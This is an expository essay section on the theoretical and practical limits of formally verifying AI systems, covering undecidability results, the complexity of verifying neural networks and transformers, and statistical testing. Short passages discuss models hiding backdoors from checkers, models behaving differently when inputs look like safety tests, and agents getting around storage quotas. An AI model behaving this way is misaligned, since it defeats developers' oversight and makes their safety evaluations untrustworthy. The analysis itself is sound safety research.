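### A verifier with weaker axioms than the system it checks

The choice of axioms makes a large difference to a verifier that has to prove `audit_up_to(n)` harmless. The table assumes that ZFC is consistent.

| Verifier's axioms | Length of the shortest proof | Status |
|---|---|---|
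| ZFC and "ZFC is consistent" | About log n | Theorem |
| ZFC | At least n^ε, at most polynomial in n | Theorem |
| PA | At least n^ε, at most exponential in n | Theorem |
| PA | Not limited by any polynomial in n | Conjecture |

The lower bound for PA follows from the one for ZFC, because we can rewrite any proof in PA as a proof in ZFC that isn't much longer.

A system that someone might build can raise the same difficulty. Suppose a controller runs a program only if it comes with a ZFC proof, of at most n symbols, that the program never opens a network connection. The verifier has to prove that the controller never runs a program that opens one. If ZFC had a contradiction slightly shorter than n symbols, someone could extend it into a proof that a given short program never opens a connection, even if the program's first instruction opens one, and the controller would run it. A proof that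 the controller is safe would therefore also prove Con_ZFC(m), for some m slightly below n.

If the verifier uses only PA and Pudlák's more specific conjecture is true, then no polynomial in n bounds the length of its proof, even though the controller may be safe, always finish, and run on a computer with fixed memory. If the controller is safe, PA has a proof for each n that checks every possible input, but for n = 1,000,000 there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ inputs. A usable proof could still exist for this n, because the conjecture is about how proof length grows and doesn't determine the length of the shortest proof for this particular n.

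Adding "ZFC is consistent" to the verifier's axioms solves the problem for this controller, because the proof is then short and works for every n. If an approved program did open a connection, a record of its run up to that point would give a ZFC proof that it had, contradicting the proof that came with the program. As with `audit`, anyone who relies on ZFC proofs has little reason to reject the added axiom.

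Changing the controller to run approved programs on a machine with no network hardware can also help, because a verifier that uses PA can then prove, without considering ZFC, that the programs open no connections. A system that reasons with stronger axioms than its verifier is therefore not necessarily hard to verify. The difficulty arises when the system's safety depends on those axioms being consistent.

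## Whether finiteness removes the obstacle or moves it

The reply that computers are finite takes the size of the computer as given. Someone who knows that a system has M bits of memory can, in principle, search its total states and settle any question about its behaviour. Critics object that a useful guarantee has to cover machines of every size, that real systems can acquire more memory as they run, and that a Turing machine describes a laptop better than an automaton with astronomically many states does. (An automaton is a finite-state system written out as a list of states and the moves between them.)

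### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita raises the objection about size against Melo and colleagues, who want AI systems to be finite machines that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can verify any one finite machine, but argues that a guarantee has to hold on every finite hardware configuration, and that no procedure can decide whether it does. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether some finite structure makes it true.

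The proof is a reduction from halting. Take a Turing machine M that starts on a blank tape, and write a sentence about a line of elements, which serve both as moments in time and as squares of the tape. The sentence states four things:

1. The elements are in order, with a first and a last.
2. At the first moment, M is in its starting state, its head is on the first square, and all squares are blank.
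3. From each moment to the next, the state, the head and the tape change exactly as M's table prescribes.
4. At some moment, M is in its halting state.

If M halts after k steps, a line of k + 1 elements makes the sentence true, because it has room for the whole run. If M never halts, no finite line makes it true, because the first three conditions force the line to record M's actual run, which never reaches a halting state. So a procedure that could always tell whether such a sentence is true in some finite structure would solve the halting problem. For the five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, the smallest suitable line has more than 47 million elements. For the unsettled six-state machines, nobody knows whether a suitable finite line exists.

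"M never reaches a forbidden state" is a claim about all finite lines. A procedure can refute every false claim of this kind by checking longer and longer lines, but no procedure can confirm all the true ones. It follows, as Kirst and Larchey-Wendling (2021) point out in *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq*, that no complete proof system exists for truth in all finite structures. In this respect, restricting attention to finite structures makes matters worse, because Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 shows that such a system does exist for truth in all structures, including infinite ones.

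Kirst and Larchey-Wendling checked the theorem by computer and worked out which vocabularies it applies to. It applies if the vocabulary has even a single two-place relation, such as "x comes before y". If the vocabulary has only one-place properties, such as "x is red", the problem is decidable. With k such properties there are at most 2ᵏ kinds of element, so for sentences without equality, only structures of up to 2ᵏ elements need checking.

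Their proof starts from a puzzle by Emil Post instead of Turing machines. Each tile in the puzzle has one string of digits above another, for example 0 over 100, 01 over 00, and 110 over 11. The task is to lay tiles in a row, using each as often as needed, so that the top and bottom rows match. Here the third, second, third and first tiles give 110011100 in both rows. Anyone can check whether a given row of tiles is a solution, but no procedure can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists. Kirst and Larchey-Wendling write that the undecidability is "rooted in the unbounded existential quantifier", meaning that a solution can be of any length.

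### Claims with and without a size limit

With a size limit, the problem is decidable. A single procedure can take any sentence and any n and determine whether the sentence is true in every structure with at most n elements, because there are only finitely many to check. The number can still be large, such as 2⁶⁴ for one two-place relation on eight elements.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that checking all configurations up to size n, for all n, amounts to checking all finite structures. This is right if one certificate must cover every n. But the owner of a particular machine needs an answer only for that machine's size, and the procedure gives an answer for any specific n.

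A claim about systems of every size can still have a short proof. The machine that replaces x with x² + 1 and halts when all its bits are 1 never halts if it starts at 0 and has three or more bits. The argument about remainders after division by 8 proves this for all those sizes at once, because it doesn't depend on the number of bits. Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't rule out such proofs, only a method that works for all sentences.

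Gumbau Mezquita would have to show that the safety of an AI system requires a claim about systems of unlimited size. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a system may modify itself, so the guarantee must cover whatever configuration comes next. But on hardware with M bits, every later version must fit in the same M bits. The program is part of the total state, so a search of the states already covers all the versions. Someone who relies on finiteness has to specify M and explain why the system will stay within it.

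Gumbau Mezquita also argues that the decidable cases are hopeless in practice, because if P ≠ PSPACE, there are specifications over fixed finite structures for which "no sub-exponential verification procedure exists". This doesn't follow. P ≠ PSPACE would rule out only polynomial-time procedures, and many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. For example, a procedure that takes n to the power log₂ n steps needs about 10³⁰ steps for n = 1,000, compared with 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. Gumbau Mezquita also describes the fixed case as demanding an explosion of memory, but PSPACE problems need only polynomial memory.

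### Systems designed for any number of parts

Some engineers need guarantees that hold for systems of any size. *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (Guillou, Sangnier and Sznajder, 2024) gives the example of protocols that keep copies of data consistent between processors, which should work for any number of processors. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen showed in 1986 that verifying such systems is undecidable in general, even if each part is a finite-state machine. This is because a row of such parts can simulate a Turing machine. If each of n parts stores one square of the tape and can pass the head to its neighbour, the row behaves like a Turing machine with n squares. The same machine with an unlimited tape halts if and only if a row of some length reaches a halted state.

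Guillou and colleagues explain that the 1986 proof needs parts with separate identities and a suitable pattern of communication. Without these, the problem is often decidable. One example is a network whose parts all run the same program and communicate only by meeting in pairs. If one part can reach a state, any number can in a large enough network, because the extra parts can copy the first. A verifier can then ignore the number of parts and collect the reachable states, adding new ones until it finds no more.

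Verifying a system for every number of parts can be easier than verifying it for one particular number. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) mentions a problem that is PSPACE-complete when the number of parts is known but in NP when it is left open. Small changes in how the parts communicate can also make verification for every number much harder. If a part can send a message to all the others at once, as well as to one at a time, the problem remains decidable, but the time needed to solve it grows at least as fast as Ackermann's function. Guillou and colleagues show that deciding whether some part can reach a given state takes only polynomial time if no state lets a part choose between sending and receiving.

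Many of these results depend on a cut-off, a number c such that a system that is correct with c parts is correct with any larger number. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (2013) shows that 2k is a cut-off for specifications about k of the parts when the parts pass a single token around a ring. *Analyzing Guarded Protocols* (2017) notes that, with a cut-off, the question about all sizes is decidable exactly when the question about one size is.

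However, using a cut-off requires knowing what it is. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* proves that a cut-off exists for every shape of network and every k, but that for some shapes no single procedure decides the specifications for every k. For those shapes, no procedure can compute the cut-off from k, because it could then decide the specifications by checking the networks up to that size.

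A company that runs thousands of copies of an AI agent would benefit from a result of this kind. But even a polynomial running time grows with the number of states in one part's program, which is small for a communication protocol but enormous for a language model.

### Memory that can grow

In a 2007 textbook, John Hopcroft, Rajeev Motwani and Jeffrey Ullman defend the unlimited tape by pointing out that a computer can ask a person to replace a full disk with an empty one. The blogger E. G. Daylight replies that this describes a computer together with a person, and that an engineer may care only about the computer. The textbook's picture is more realistic for AI agents, since an agent may be able to rent storage without asking anyone. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes that people can extend a computer's memory "but not indefinitely".

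An unknown limit on memory is different from no limit. If a deterministic program's memory use has a limit, we can run the program, watch for a repeated state, and eventually find out whether it halts, even if we never learn the limit. But we can't tell how long to wait, and no procedure can determine, for every program, whether its memory use has a limit.

Verification is harder if it has to be finished before anyone decides how much memory the system will get. Every machine the owner might buy is finite, but a certificate valid for all of them has to cover arbitrarily large memories, so Trakhtenbrot's theorem and Apt and Kozen's theorem become relevant.

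A verifier therefore needs an upper limit on memory, though not the exact amount. It should check every size up to the limit, not just the largest, because a program that runs out of memory at 8 gigabytes may enter an error routine that it would never reach with 16. There is always some physical limit, such as Lloyd's estimate of 10¹²⁰ bits for the observable universe, which makes the question decidable in principle. A limit that helps in practice has to come from something like a storage quota, which works only if the agent can't get around it by opening its own account.

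A further difficulty is that an agent with fixed memory can store notes on outside servers and read them later. In a Turing machine, the head and table are a finite-state system, and only the tape is unlimited. The agent corresponds to the head and table, and it uses the internet as its tape. So the agent's being finite doesn't make the combined behaviour of the agent and the internet decidable.

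If the specification concerns only the agent's own actions, the verifier can still treat whatever the servers return as arbitrary input, though this will cause some false alarms. Suppose an agent records on a server that a customer has withdrawn consent, and checks the record before sending an email. The verifier reports a violation because it must assume the server could return an altered record. The designers can remove this false alarm by storing the withdrawal in the agent's own memory.

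This method doesn't work for a specification about the wider world, such as "no computer anywhere ends up running a copy of the agent's code". To check that specification, the verifier needs a description of the other computers, and the argument from finiteness applies only if their number and memory are limited. Those who say that openness makes safety undecidable have to show both that the agent can reach extra storage and that whether it violates the specification depends on what it computes there.

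### Whether a laptop is a Turing machine

Knowing a program's memory limit may be of little help. A program that uses one kilobyte has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible memory states, an example from Har-Peled's lecture slides, *Algorithms & Models of Computation* (2020). Hopcroft, Motwani and Ullman call it "unproductive" to treat computers as finite automata, and many computer scientists would agree that the Turing machine is the better model, although its unlimited tape is unrealistic.

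Noosphere89 (2025) defends this view in *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?*, a post that quotes at length from an essay of the same name. On this account, "unbounded memory" means that the program's text sets no limit on memory, even if physics does. A program that counts the symbols in its input can stay the same when the computer gets more memory. A finite automaton that counts needs a separate state for each number, so a large enough input requires a different automaton. The Turing machine therefore describes what stays the same when people upgrade their computers.

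The model with unlimited memory is also useful for verifying software. Euclid's algorithm, for example, can be proved correct without considering memory. If we describe the same algorithm as a finite automaton on 64-bit numbers, it has 2¹²⁸ starting pairs, and a list of its states would not show why its answers are right.

One commenter on the post, jbash, objects that a device with limited storage can't meet a definition of "Turing-complete" that requires unlimited storage. The 6502, a processor used in early home computers, can address only 64 kilobytes, and jbash points out that every later chip has some limit too. Noosphere89 concludes that the two of them are using different definitions, which seems right. Both accept that physical computers are bounded, and their disagreement about the term doesn't affect what anyone can verify.

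Daylight's more useful objection is that Hopcroft, Motwani and Ullman, who argue that computers and Turing machines can simulate each other, compare the Turing machine with a mathematical model of a computer rather than a physical one. They assume an endless supply of disks at one point and a fixed word length at another. These assumptions are reasonable, but others are possible. Daylight would prefer to model the computer as a linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine whose tape is only as long as its input and whose halting problem is decidable. Mathematics can't determine which model to use because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the relation between a physical computer and an abstract one isn't part of the mathematical theory of computation.

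We can test an idealisation by checking whether its conclusions survive when we remove the false assumption. If we drop the assumption of unlimited memory, the proof about Euclid's algorithm still holds for numbers that fit into memory, but halting becomes decidable once the tape has a known end. The problem remains computationally hard, since deciding whether machines with fixed memory halt is PSPACE-complete. So people who use the Turing machine to argue that nobody can verify a laptop have to base the argument on computational hardness, which means relying on conjectures and worst-case assumptions.

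Those who prefer the finite-automaton model have to show, too, that it lets somebody verify something, and a machine with gigabytes of memory has too many states to search. The University of Amsterdam's *Taking the Finiteness of Computers into Account* challenges researchers to redesign theoretical computer science around finite devices, but acknowledges that it isn't obvious when that challenge would count as met.

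Undecidability still applies directly to a tool that analyzes programs without knowing which computers will run them. The tool's developers should expect it to answer "unknown" for some programs, however much they improve it. Daylight also thinks undecidability has a practical role when people are explicit about what they are modelling.

### The undecidable spectral gap

Physicists use a similar idealisation when they treat a piece of material as infinitely large. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that this can make a basic physical question undecidable. The spectral gap is the difference between the lowest energy a system can have and the next lowest. Their systems are square grids of L × L particles, in which the same rule governs every pair of neighbours. A system is gapped if the gap stays above some fixed value as L grows without limit,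 and gapless if the possible energies merge into a continuum directly above the lowest one. (These definitions leave out some systems, but none of the ones in the proof.)

For every positive whole number n, Cubitt and colleagues construct a rule that gives a gapped system if a certain universal Turing machine halts on input n, and a gapless one if it doesn't. In the lowest-energy state, the grid contains a pattern of squares whose sides are powers of 4. Along one edge of each square, the particles encode a run of the machine, with as much tape as fits. Each run that halts adds some energy. On a small grid, no square is large enough for the machine to halt, so the system looks gapless. If the machine does halt on n, a gap of 1 suddenly appears at some larger size.

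Finite samples remain decidable. A program can calculate the energies of a finite grid to any accuracy because they are the eigenvalues of a finite matrix, although for 100 two-state particles that matrix has 2¹⁰⁰ rows. *Comment on "On the uncomputability of the spectral gap"* (2016), by the same researchers, defines the problem as one about a number of particles that grows to infinity. The theorem does imply that no general method can extrapolate from small grids to large ones, because no procedure can compute the size at which the change occurs.

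Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues calculated that size for some simpler systems in *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions* (2015). Below that size, the lowest-energy state is classical, with each particle in a definite state of its own. Above it, the particles are entangled across the whole grid. The last column of the table assumes a typical atomic spacing of 0.3 nanometres.

| States per particle | Threshold (particles per side) | Length of a side |
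|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 4.5 nanometres |
| 7 | 84 | 25 nanometres |
| 8 | 420 | 126 nanometres |
| 9 | 3.3 × 10⁷ | 1 centimetre |
| 10 | 5.2 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴ | Far larger than the observable universe |

With eight states per particle, the infinite model correctly describes a sample one millimetre wide, while a simulation of a 100 × 100 grid would be misleading. With ten states, the infinite model is wrong about every sample that could ever exist. The model is useful only for samples larger than the threshold size at which they start to behave as it predicts. Bausch and colleagues show that this threshold can grow faster than any computable function as the number of states per particle increases.

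A program that needs 10³⁶⁵³⁴ bits of memory before it does harm is unsafe in Turing's model but harmless on any real computer. However, a program that is safe with unlimited memory is also safe on a real computer, provided it does no harm when memory runs out. Proofs of safety in Turing's model are therefore more useful to engineers than the model's impossibility theorems.

Cubitt and colleagues call their models "highly artificial" and don't know whether the result would hold under small changes to the rules. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extends it to chains of particles, and *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024) extends it to more symmetric interactions. None of these theorems shows that a system somebody wants to build changes suddenly at some large size. But a developer who tests ten cooperating agents and then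 deploys a million needs a reason, such as a proved cut-off, to believe that nothing changes in between.

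## How hard it is to verify neural networks

Most AI systems rely on neural networks, which are simpler than programs in general. A network without loops always halts, so the hard part is proving that a property holds for every possible input. How much computation this takes depends on the type of network and, for networks that read text, on how long the text can be and how precisely the network calculates.

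### ReLU networks

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In symbols, it computes max(0, b + w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ). A typical verification question is whether any inputs within specified ranges break a specified linear condition on the output.

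The question is decidable, even though the inputs can be any real numbers in the range and so can't all be tried. Each unit is either on, with a positive sum, or off, and once we fix which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. Linear programming, a standard method for solving linear inequalities, then quickly finds an input that fits this on/off pattern and breaks the condition, or shows that there is none. A network with k units has at most 2ᵏ patterns, so we can settle the question by checking each one.

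For large k this takes far too long, and there is probably no method that is always much faster. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the question is NP-complete, as Agarwal reports in *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026). We can see why it is so hard by translating 3SAT into a network. Write 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and take the condition "x or y or not z", which logicians call a clause. It fails only if x and y are 0 and z is 1. Two small formulas are enough for the translation:

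```
clause "x or y or not z":     max(0, z − x − y)
x has to be 0 or 1:           x − max(0, 2x − 1)
```

The first formula gives 1 if the clause fails and 0 for the other seven combinations of true and false. If we add up one such unit for each clause, the total is the number of clauses that fail. But the inputs are real numbers, so setting x, y and z to ½ would also give 0 without making any of them true or false. To prevent this, we add a copy of the second formula for every variable. It is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

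The network's output is then never negative, and it is 0 exactly when the inputs are true/false values that satisfy every clause. So a verifier that could always tell whether the output can reach 0 would solve 3SAT. A problem with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only 600 units in a single layer.

### Transformers with unlimited precision

Language models use a different kind of network, the transformer, which turns each token of a text into a list of numbers. For each position in the text, an attention layer scores the other positions, averages their numbers using weights based on those scores, and passes the result through a small ReLU network. The softmax rule gives higher scores more weight but gives every position some, while hardmax divides all the weight among the positions with the highest score.

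An encoder is a transformer that reads a text and gives a verdict on it, as a spam filter does. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether a given encoder accepts any text. Many verification tasks involve this question. For example, to check that an encoder accepts only texts in which a value follows every keyword, one can look for an accepted text in which a value is missing.

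Whether an encoder accepts at least one text is undecidable for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study. The proof uses a puzzle with square tiles and rules about which tiles may be next to each other in a row or in consecutive rows. The first row has one tile, and each later row has one more than the row before. A text lists the tiles row by row, and the encoder uses attention to compare each tile with its neighbour in the same row and the matching tile in the next row. It accepts the text if every rule is satisfied and the first and last tiles are the required ones. Since the rows can record the successive steps of a Turing machine, the existence of an acceptable text can depend on whether that machine halts. As in Trakhtenbrot's theorem, checking any particular text is easy, but the problem is undecidable because there is no limit on the text's length.

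The encoder has to work out the exact row and column of each tile, so its numbers need more bits as the text gets longer. The question remains undecidable even if the number of bits is only proportional to the logarithm of the text's length.

This proof needs hardmax, while most real models use softmax. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to softmax, using transformers with just two attention layers and no information about word order. If all the attention scores are equal, softmax takes a plain average, which gives each token's share of the text. From these shares, the transformer can compare polynomials in the token counts. For instance, it could accept a text exactly when the square of the number of a's is one more than twice the square of the number of b's. A text with three a's and two b's qualifies, because 9 = 8 + 1.

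Hilbert asked in 1900 for a procedure that decides whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that there is none. For any such equation, one can build a transformer that accepts at least one text if and only if the equation has a solution. So no procedure can decide, for every such transformer, whether it accepts at least one text. Here too, the transformer's numbers must be precise enough to distinguish texts of any length.

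A chatbot is usually a decoder, which writes one token at a time and reads what it has already written. The 2023 survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* reports that decoders are Turing-complete if they can take an unlimited number of intermediate steps, in which case Rice's theorem applies to them.

### Why fixed precision makes the question decidable

Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that this makes the question about encoders decidable, even without a limit on the length of the text.

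Suppose a chip stores fractions in 8 bits, in steps of 1/256. If a position spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 others, each should get a weight of 1/1,000, which rounds to 0. The encoder therefore can't count exactly how often a token occurs in a long text. It also has only 2ᵇ position labels if it stores them in b bits, so positions in a longer text have to share labels. The proof shows that one can keep cutting stretches out of a long accepted text, without changing anything the encoder can detect, until the text's length is at most exponential in the size of the encoder. If the encoder accepts any text, it therefore accepts one of at most that length, so searching those texts determines whether it accepts any at all. The argument resembles the one showing that a machine with fixed memory must eventually repeat a state.

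The search is still enormous. If an encoder's position labels repeat at regular intervals, as is common in practice, the problem is in NEXPTIME, with the accepted text as the certificate. If the labels can follow any pattern, the problem is decidable but NEXPTIME-hard, so it is provably intractable.

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that verification is even harder for transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, even at fixed precision. The proof uses texts that encode a table, with a binary counter that numbers the columns and restarts at zero for each row. A small transformer can check that each number is one more than the last, and it can find the cell in the same column of the previous row by looking for the most recent earlier place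 with the same number. Since N bits can number 2ᴺ columns, the table can record the run of a machine with an exponentially long tape.

As a result, a fairly small transformer may accept only extremely long texts. For every n, there is a transformer whose size is polynomial in n and whose shortest accepted text has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸. The difficulty of the problem depends on details of the attention mechanism. If every position attends only to earlier ones and selects the first match instead of the most recent, the complexity falls to NEXPTIME. Bergsträßer and colleagues also show that deciding whether two of their transformers accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete. A developer who wants to be sure that compressing a model did not change its behavior faces a question of this kind.

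| Model | Question | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Does any input in a given range break a linear condition? | NP-complete |
| Encoder with hardmax, precision grows with the text | Does it accept any text? | Undecidable |
| Encoder with softmax, unlimited precision | Does it accept any text? | Undecidable |
| Encoder with fixed precision, regularly repeating position labels | Does it accept any text? | In NEXPTIME |
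| Encoder with fixed precision, any position labels | Does it accept any text? | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Transformer that attends to one position at a time | Does it accept any text? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Encoder with hardmax | Does it accept any text of at most n tokens? | NP-complete |
| Decoder with unlimited steps | Does it have a given nontrivial behavioural property? | Undecidable |

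For a deployed model, the row with the limit of n tokens is probably the most informative. No context window can hold 10³⁰⁸ symbols, so it doesn't matter what the model would do with such a text. If the window holds n tokens, a text that causes a violation is a short certificate, because one run of the model confirms the violation. This puts the problem in NP, whatever the precision. (If we measure the question's size by the number of digits in n, the same problem is NEXPTIME-complete, because a limit of a million has only seven digits.) Fixed precision therefore matters most to someone who wants a guarantee for texts of every length.

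### Two papers on verifying alignment

Two recent papers apply results of this kind to alignment. Agarwal argues that no verifier can be both sound and complete and also run in polynomial time. The first part of the argument combines the NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks with Rice's theorem for Turing-complete architectures. Agarwal accepts that only the NP-hardness result applies to language models with fixed context windows and finite precision.

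The second part, about evidence, uses the example of a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same answers in every test outside the narrow gap between those values. With n tests, some gap has a width of at least 1/(n + 1), so an aligned and a misaligned system can always agree on all the tests. Agarwal concludes that a sound and fast verifier has to reject some aligned systems, even if P = NP.

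The argument works for a tester who sees only the system's outputs. But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, so it can read θ. If θ is 0.04, the system is aligned, and no tests are necessary. Similarly, if P = NP, a verifier that reads a ReLU network's weights could answer every question about linear conditions correctly in polynomial time. So the second part is a limit on testing, and the case against a sound, complete and fast verifier depends on the first part.

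Yao (2025) proves in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. The proof converts a logical formula with m variables into a system that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe if and only if all 2ᵐ inputs make the formula true, and deciding whether they do is a standard coNP-complete problem.

Yao extends the result to systems that are allowed a small error rate, as long as the permitted rate is below 2⁻ᵐ. This adds very little, because a single unsafe input out of 2ᵐ already makes the error rate 2⁻ᵐ, so any lower limit still requires perfection. The threshold 2⁻ᵐ also shrinks as the system becomes more complex, which contradicts Yao's claim that a realistic limit for dangerous systems, one failure in a billion, falls into the intractable range if the system is complex enough. One in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only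 if m is at most 29, and then there are at most 537 million inputs, which a computer can try one by one. For m = 100, the theorem covers only error rates below about 10⁻³⁰.

Another of Yao's theorems states that networks that remain safe when their inputs change slightly make up exactly zero per cent of all possible networks, which would make verification almost pointless. The proof relies on the fact that a small change to a network's weights can reduce its margin of safety. But a network with margin to spare stays safe if the change is small enough, so such networks occupy a region with positive volume. In Yao's own simulation, 0.372 per cent of 50,000 random systems met a looser standard of safety, so a verifier would have some safe systems to find.

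### What verifiers can do in practice

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so we can't infer from it how long a verifier takes on networks that people have trained. Researchers compare their tools on such networks every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Many of the properties concern robustness, for example that a network that reads handwritten digits gives the same answer when each pixel of a particular image changes by at most a small amount.

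A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and "unknown" or running out of time scored zero, so the rules strongly favoured soundness over guessing. The time limits for one set of problems could total at most six hours, an average of 3.6 minutes each for a set of 100. α,β-CROWN won, running on a machine with a single graphics processor.

The quickest way to verify a network is to calculate, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each unit's output, but these ranges may be much too wide. For example, suppose two units both copy an input x between 0 and 1, and the network outputs their difference. The output is always 0. But the separate ranges for the two units don't capture that their values are always equal, so the calculated output range is −1 to 1.

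Agarwal tried this method on a network with two inputs and one layer of 32 ReLU units. The network was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. The method certified smaller squares inside it, covering up to 49 per cent of its area, but was inconclusive for the whole square. Each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so an exact verifier could settle the question with at most 529 small calculations. Agarwal presents the experiment as confirmation that a sound and fast verifier must leave gaps, but it shows a weakness of one crude method.

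The best tools start by computing narrower ranges, taking into account how the units depend on one another. If the result is still inconclusive, they choose a unit that could be either on or off and consider the two cases separately. Each case has one fewer uncertain unit, so its ranges become narrower. The tools keep splitting cases until they have proved the property in all of them or found an input that violates it. In the worst case this means going through all 2ᵏ patterns, but the ranges often settle large groups of patterns at once. The team behind α,β-CROWN reports that a new technique for ruling out cases cut both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half when they verified networks used to prove that a controller is stable.

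The networks in the competition range from aircraft collision-avoidance systems with 300 hidden units to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The largest open-weight language models have a trillion weights or more, at least 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. But the range of inputs a property covers matters more than the number of weights. If a property covers only slight changes to one image, most units stay on or stay off for all of them, so the verifier has to split few units into separate on and off cases. A property such as "no prompt makes the model reveal a password" covers prompts that have almost nothing in common, and nearly every unit may switch.

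Tools such as α,β-CROWN can also calculate ranges for transformers, but Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange note that existing methods for verifying transformers are incomplete. Bergsträßer and colleagues consider transformers "largely out of reach" of practical verification. They suggest looking for types of transformer that can't encode the large counters their proof depends on, because these may be easier to verify. Nobody has shown that trained language models contain anything like the counters or tile puzzles in the proofs, but that alone doesn't provide a way to verify them.

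### Whether the worst case matters

Großmann acknowledges that results like these don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but argues that the worst case is the right standard for a general guarantee. Yao argues that the worst case matters more for advanced AI than for ordinary software. A capable system with the wrong goals would search for unusual situations where it can do harm, and a single failure could be catastrophic.

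This combines two different worst cases. One is the worst input for a given system, and Yao is right that a safety guarantee has to cover it. A sound verifier already does, because it covers every input in the specified range, including any that an adversary might choose. The other is the worst system for a given verifier, which the complexity theorems address. An adversary who searches for harmful inputs doesn't make the system any harder to verify. If a verifier proves that a particular network is safe on every input, it doesn't matter that the verifier would fail on other networks.

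The worst case matters if someone chooses the network to defeat the verifier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a builder can hide harmful behaviour in a model so well that no efficient checker will find it, so someone who downloads a model from an unknown supplier can't assume that it resembles the networks on which verifiers do well. A sound verifier would probably return "unknown" for a model with hidden behaviour like this, and the user could reject it for that reason.

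Developers who train their own networks can try to make them easier to verify. The makers of CORA, another tool in the competition, also use it to train robust networks, with calculations like those it uses for verification. This gives network developers some of the freedom that seL4's developers had to write a kernel they could verify. Networks trained this way may be somewhat less accurate, and methods that work for small image classifiers may not work for language models.

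Training could also make a network harder to verify without anyone intending it, for example if the network learned to hide its behaviour from its developers. The complexity theorems don't determine how likely that is.

### What statistical testing can replace

When a proof would take too much computation, developers can test a system on a random sample of inputs. If a system fails on a share p of its inputs, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3/n, this is about 5 per cent. So if a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than one input in a thousand. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on how large the network is or how it works, so this method is practical for models that no verifier can handle.

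Testing can therefore replace a proof if occasional failures are tolerable and the tests come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. A spam filter can tolerate some failures, for example, because losing a few messages does limited harm. NNV, one of the tools in the competition, offers a similar compromise with an option that can handle larger networks and inputs than its exact methods but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

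Very low failure rates take a huge number of tests to verify. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion uses would take about three billion tests without a failure. Even that failure rate may not be low enough, since Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second would still fail about every 11.6 days. The calculation counts every failure as a catastrophe, which is too pessimistic for most systems, but rare failures can still add up quickly at that speed.

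Random tests also provide little protection against an attacker. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 2¹⁰⁰, random testing will almost certainly never find such a prompt, and neither will users who choose prompts at random. An attacker who examines the model's weights, or improves a prompt step by step, might find one in an afternoon. Developers can test with simulated attacks instead, but then the calculation above no longer applies, because nobody knows whether the next attacker will use the same methods. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that the 0.1 per cent of cases a model fails are more informative than a score of 99.9 per cent, since a safety claim has to rule out those failures.

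A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Großmann cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on descriptions of how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which made them look safer. The formula assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the model's behaviour, and if they aren't, more tests of the same kind would not correct the error. A proof about the network's weights would avoid this problem because it covers every input, including those that don't look like tests.

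Agarwal recommends that every safety claim state which inputs it covers and what kind of guarantee it gives. One of Agarwal's examples is OpenAI's 2023 statement that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor to produce disallowed content, which OpenAI measured on its own set of prompts. The result may be a good reason to prefer the newer model, but it guarantees nothing about how either model responds to other prompts.

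## Verifying oneself, one's equals and one's successors

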